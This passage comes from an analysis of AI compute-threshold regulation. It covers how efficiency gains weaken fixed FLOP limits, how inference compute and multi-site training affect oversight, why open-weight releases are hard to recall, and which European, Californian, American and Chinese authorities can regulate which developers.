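A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^25 in 2026 and 10^24 in 2027. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the European threshold, yet it roughly matched GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates used almost four times the threshold. Kumar and Manning cite the usual reply that compute is only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. New capabilities tend to appear first in the models of developers with the most compute, so a threshold can still give regulators an early view of them. But it won't keep others from getting the same capabilities, and the Commission would have to use its power to designate smaller models to cover future ones like DeepSeek-V3.

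Developers have also shifted compute from initial training to later stages, and American ones reportedly use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques. The European and Californian totals include later training, which largely answers this part of the objection. Neither total includes the compute a model uses to work through a problem for a user, which can make the same model far more capable. For this reason, Epoch AI couldn't estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from their test scores. This omission is becoming more important because capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than compute as a whole. Controls on chips and cloud customers cover this use, since answering difficult questions for many users takes data centers full of chips.

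Developers may also train one model across several sites, which would make each site less conspicuous but make little difference for the largest runs. If the leading system of 2030 needs 9 gigawatts, as Pilz and colleagues project, dividing it among ten sites would leave each with 900 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 2 used in September 2026. Satellite images would still show all ten. Medium-sized runs are harder to detect, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many runs that don't need a giant site. Records of chip sales and rentals are more useful for detecting these runs, because spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

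Open-weight models are the most difficult case. The Commission could order OpenAI to withdraw a closed model, but the same order to Z.ai would achieve little, because nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few for outsiders to detect. Compute controls can limit how many copies someone runs, which matters for automated fraud or large-scale hacking, but they do little about dangers that need only one copy. To prevent those, regulators would have to act before developers publish the weights. Open models lag closed ones by about four months, which gives regulators about that much warning.

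### Which developers governments can reach today

Several authorities can regulate the large American developers. California can require them to explain their safety plans, although a $1 million penalty is trivial for companies of this size. The Commission can impose much larger fines and exclude them from a major market, if it has the staff to build a case. The federal government has the most direct power, as its export-license letter to Anthropic showed, but no federal law in force imposes safety duties based on a compute threshold.

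Chinese developers answer mainly to the Chinese government. The European Commission can question those that offer models in Europe, but a threat to close the European market has less effect on a company that gives its weights away. The US government can make their chips scarcer and more expensive, and can now limit how much computing power they rent abroad, but these powers don't let it inspect a model or delay a release. Once the weights are public, the people running them are constrained only by their cloud provider, if they use one, and by the law where they live.
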